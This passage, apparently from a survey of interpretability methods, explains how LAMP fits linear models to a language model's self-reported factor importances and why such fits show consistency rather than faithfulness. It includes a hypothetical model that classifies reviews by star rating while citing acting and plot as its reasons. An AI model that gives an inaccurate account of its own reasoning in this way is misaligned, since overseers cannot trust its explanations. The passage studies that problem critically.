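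The researchers chose how the attributes varied, so their fits show that the attributes affected the choices and roughly how much. Where they had planted the weights, they also knew where the preferences came from. But neither the fits nor the planted weights show how the networks made the decisions. A network could compare the flats one attribute at a time or calculate a total for each flat, and the fitted weights could be the same, as with Hoffman's two ways of adding X and Y.

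### Fitting a line to a model's stated reasons

Plunkett and colleagues compared a model's reports with a fit to its choices, whereas Chen and colleagues used the reports as the inputs to a fit. In their method, LAMP, a language model classifies a text, states a probability for its answer, and lists the factors behind that answer with a numerical importance for each. They usually combined the factors into five.

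They then changed the importance numbers at random, sent the text back with the new numbers, and asked for a new probability. After many rounds they fitted a linear model from the importance numbers to the probabilities. For a film review, a higher importance for "poor acting" might go with a lower stated probability that the review is positive.

The size of the changes matters because a straight line fits a curve only over a short distance. Chen and colleagues estimate the error of the fit as

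error = ‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ)

where δ is the largest change allowed, H measures the curvature, σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of queries and d is the number of factors. Large changes increase the first term, because the curve bends away from the line. Small changes increase the second, because noise hides the slope. The best compromise is

δ = (9dσ²/(n‖H‖²))^(1/(4+d))

With five factors, a model whose curvature is four times as strong needs changes about a quarter smaller. An investigator using LIME makes a similar compromise when choosing how quickly the weights fall with distance.

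Chen and colleagues tested four models on film reviews, harmless prompts that look harmful, and hate speech. Linear fits explained between 16% and 42% of the variance in the models' stated probabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to a flat response when a model is nearly certain, which leaves little variation to explain. That may be part of the reason, but even the best fit left more than half of the variance unexplained.

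In another test, they had a language model rewrite each text to match the altered importance numbers. In one film review, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". They then asked for a new probability and new importance numbers, and used the fitted line to predict the probability from the importance numbers. The predictions were generally better than always guessing 0.5 or the average prediction. But the model itself reported both the probabilities and the importance numbers, so the test mainly shows that its reports are consistent.

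They also showed some of the results to three gastroenterologists. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gastroenterologists agreed with the direction of the fitted weights slightly more often (0.697) than they agreed with one another (0.635). This suggests that the factors were medically plausible. But a model could list plausible symptoms and still have based its diagnosis on something else in the file.

Chen and colleagues state that the fitted line should not be used to explain the underlying mechanism. It shows how strongly, if at all, the stated probability responds to the stated importance of a factor, but it can't show that the factor affected the original answer. Suppose a model classifies a film review by its star rating but lists the acting and the plot as its reasons. If the new prompt gives the acting more importance, the model may well adjust its probability to match, and the line could fit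 perfectly. To find out whether the acting mattered, an investigator would have to change only what the review says about the acting and see whether the classification changes.
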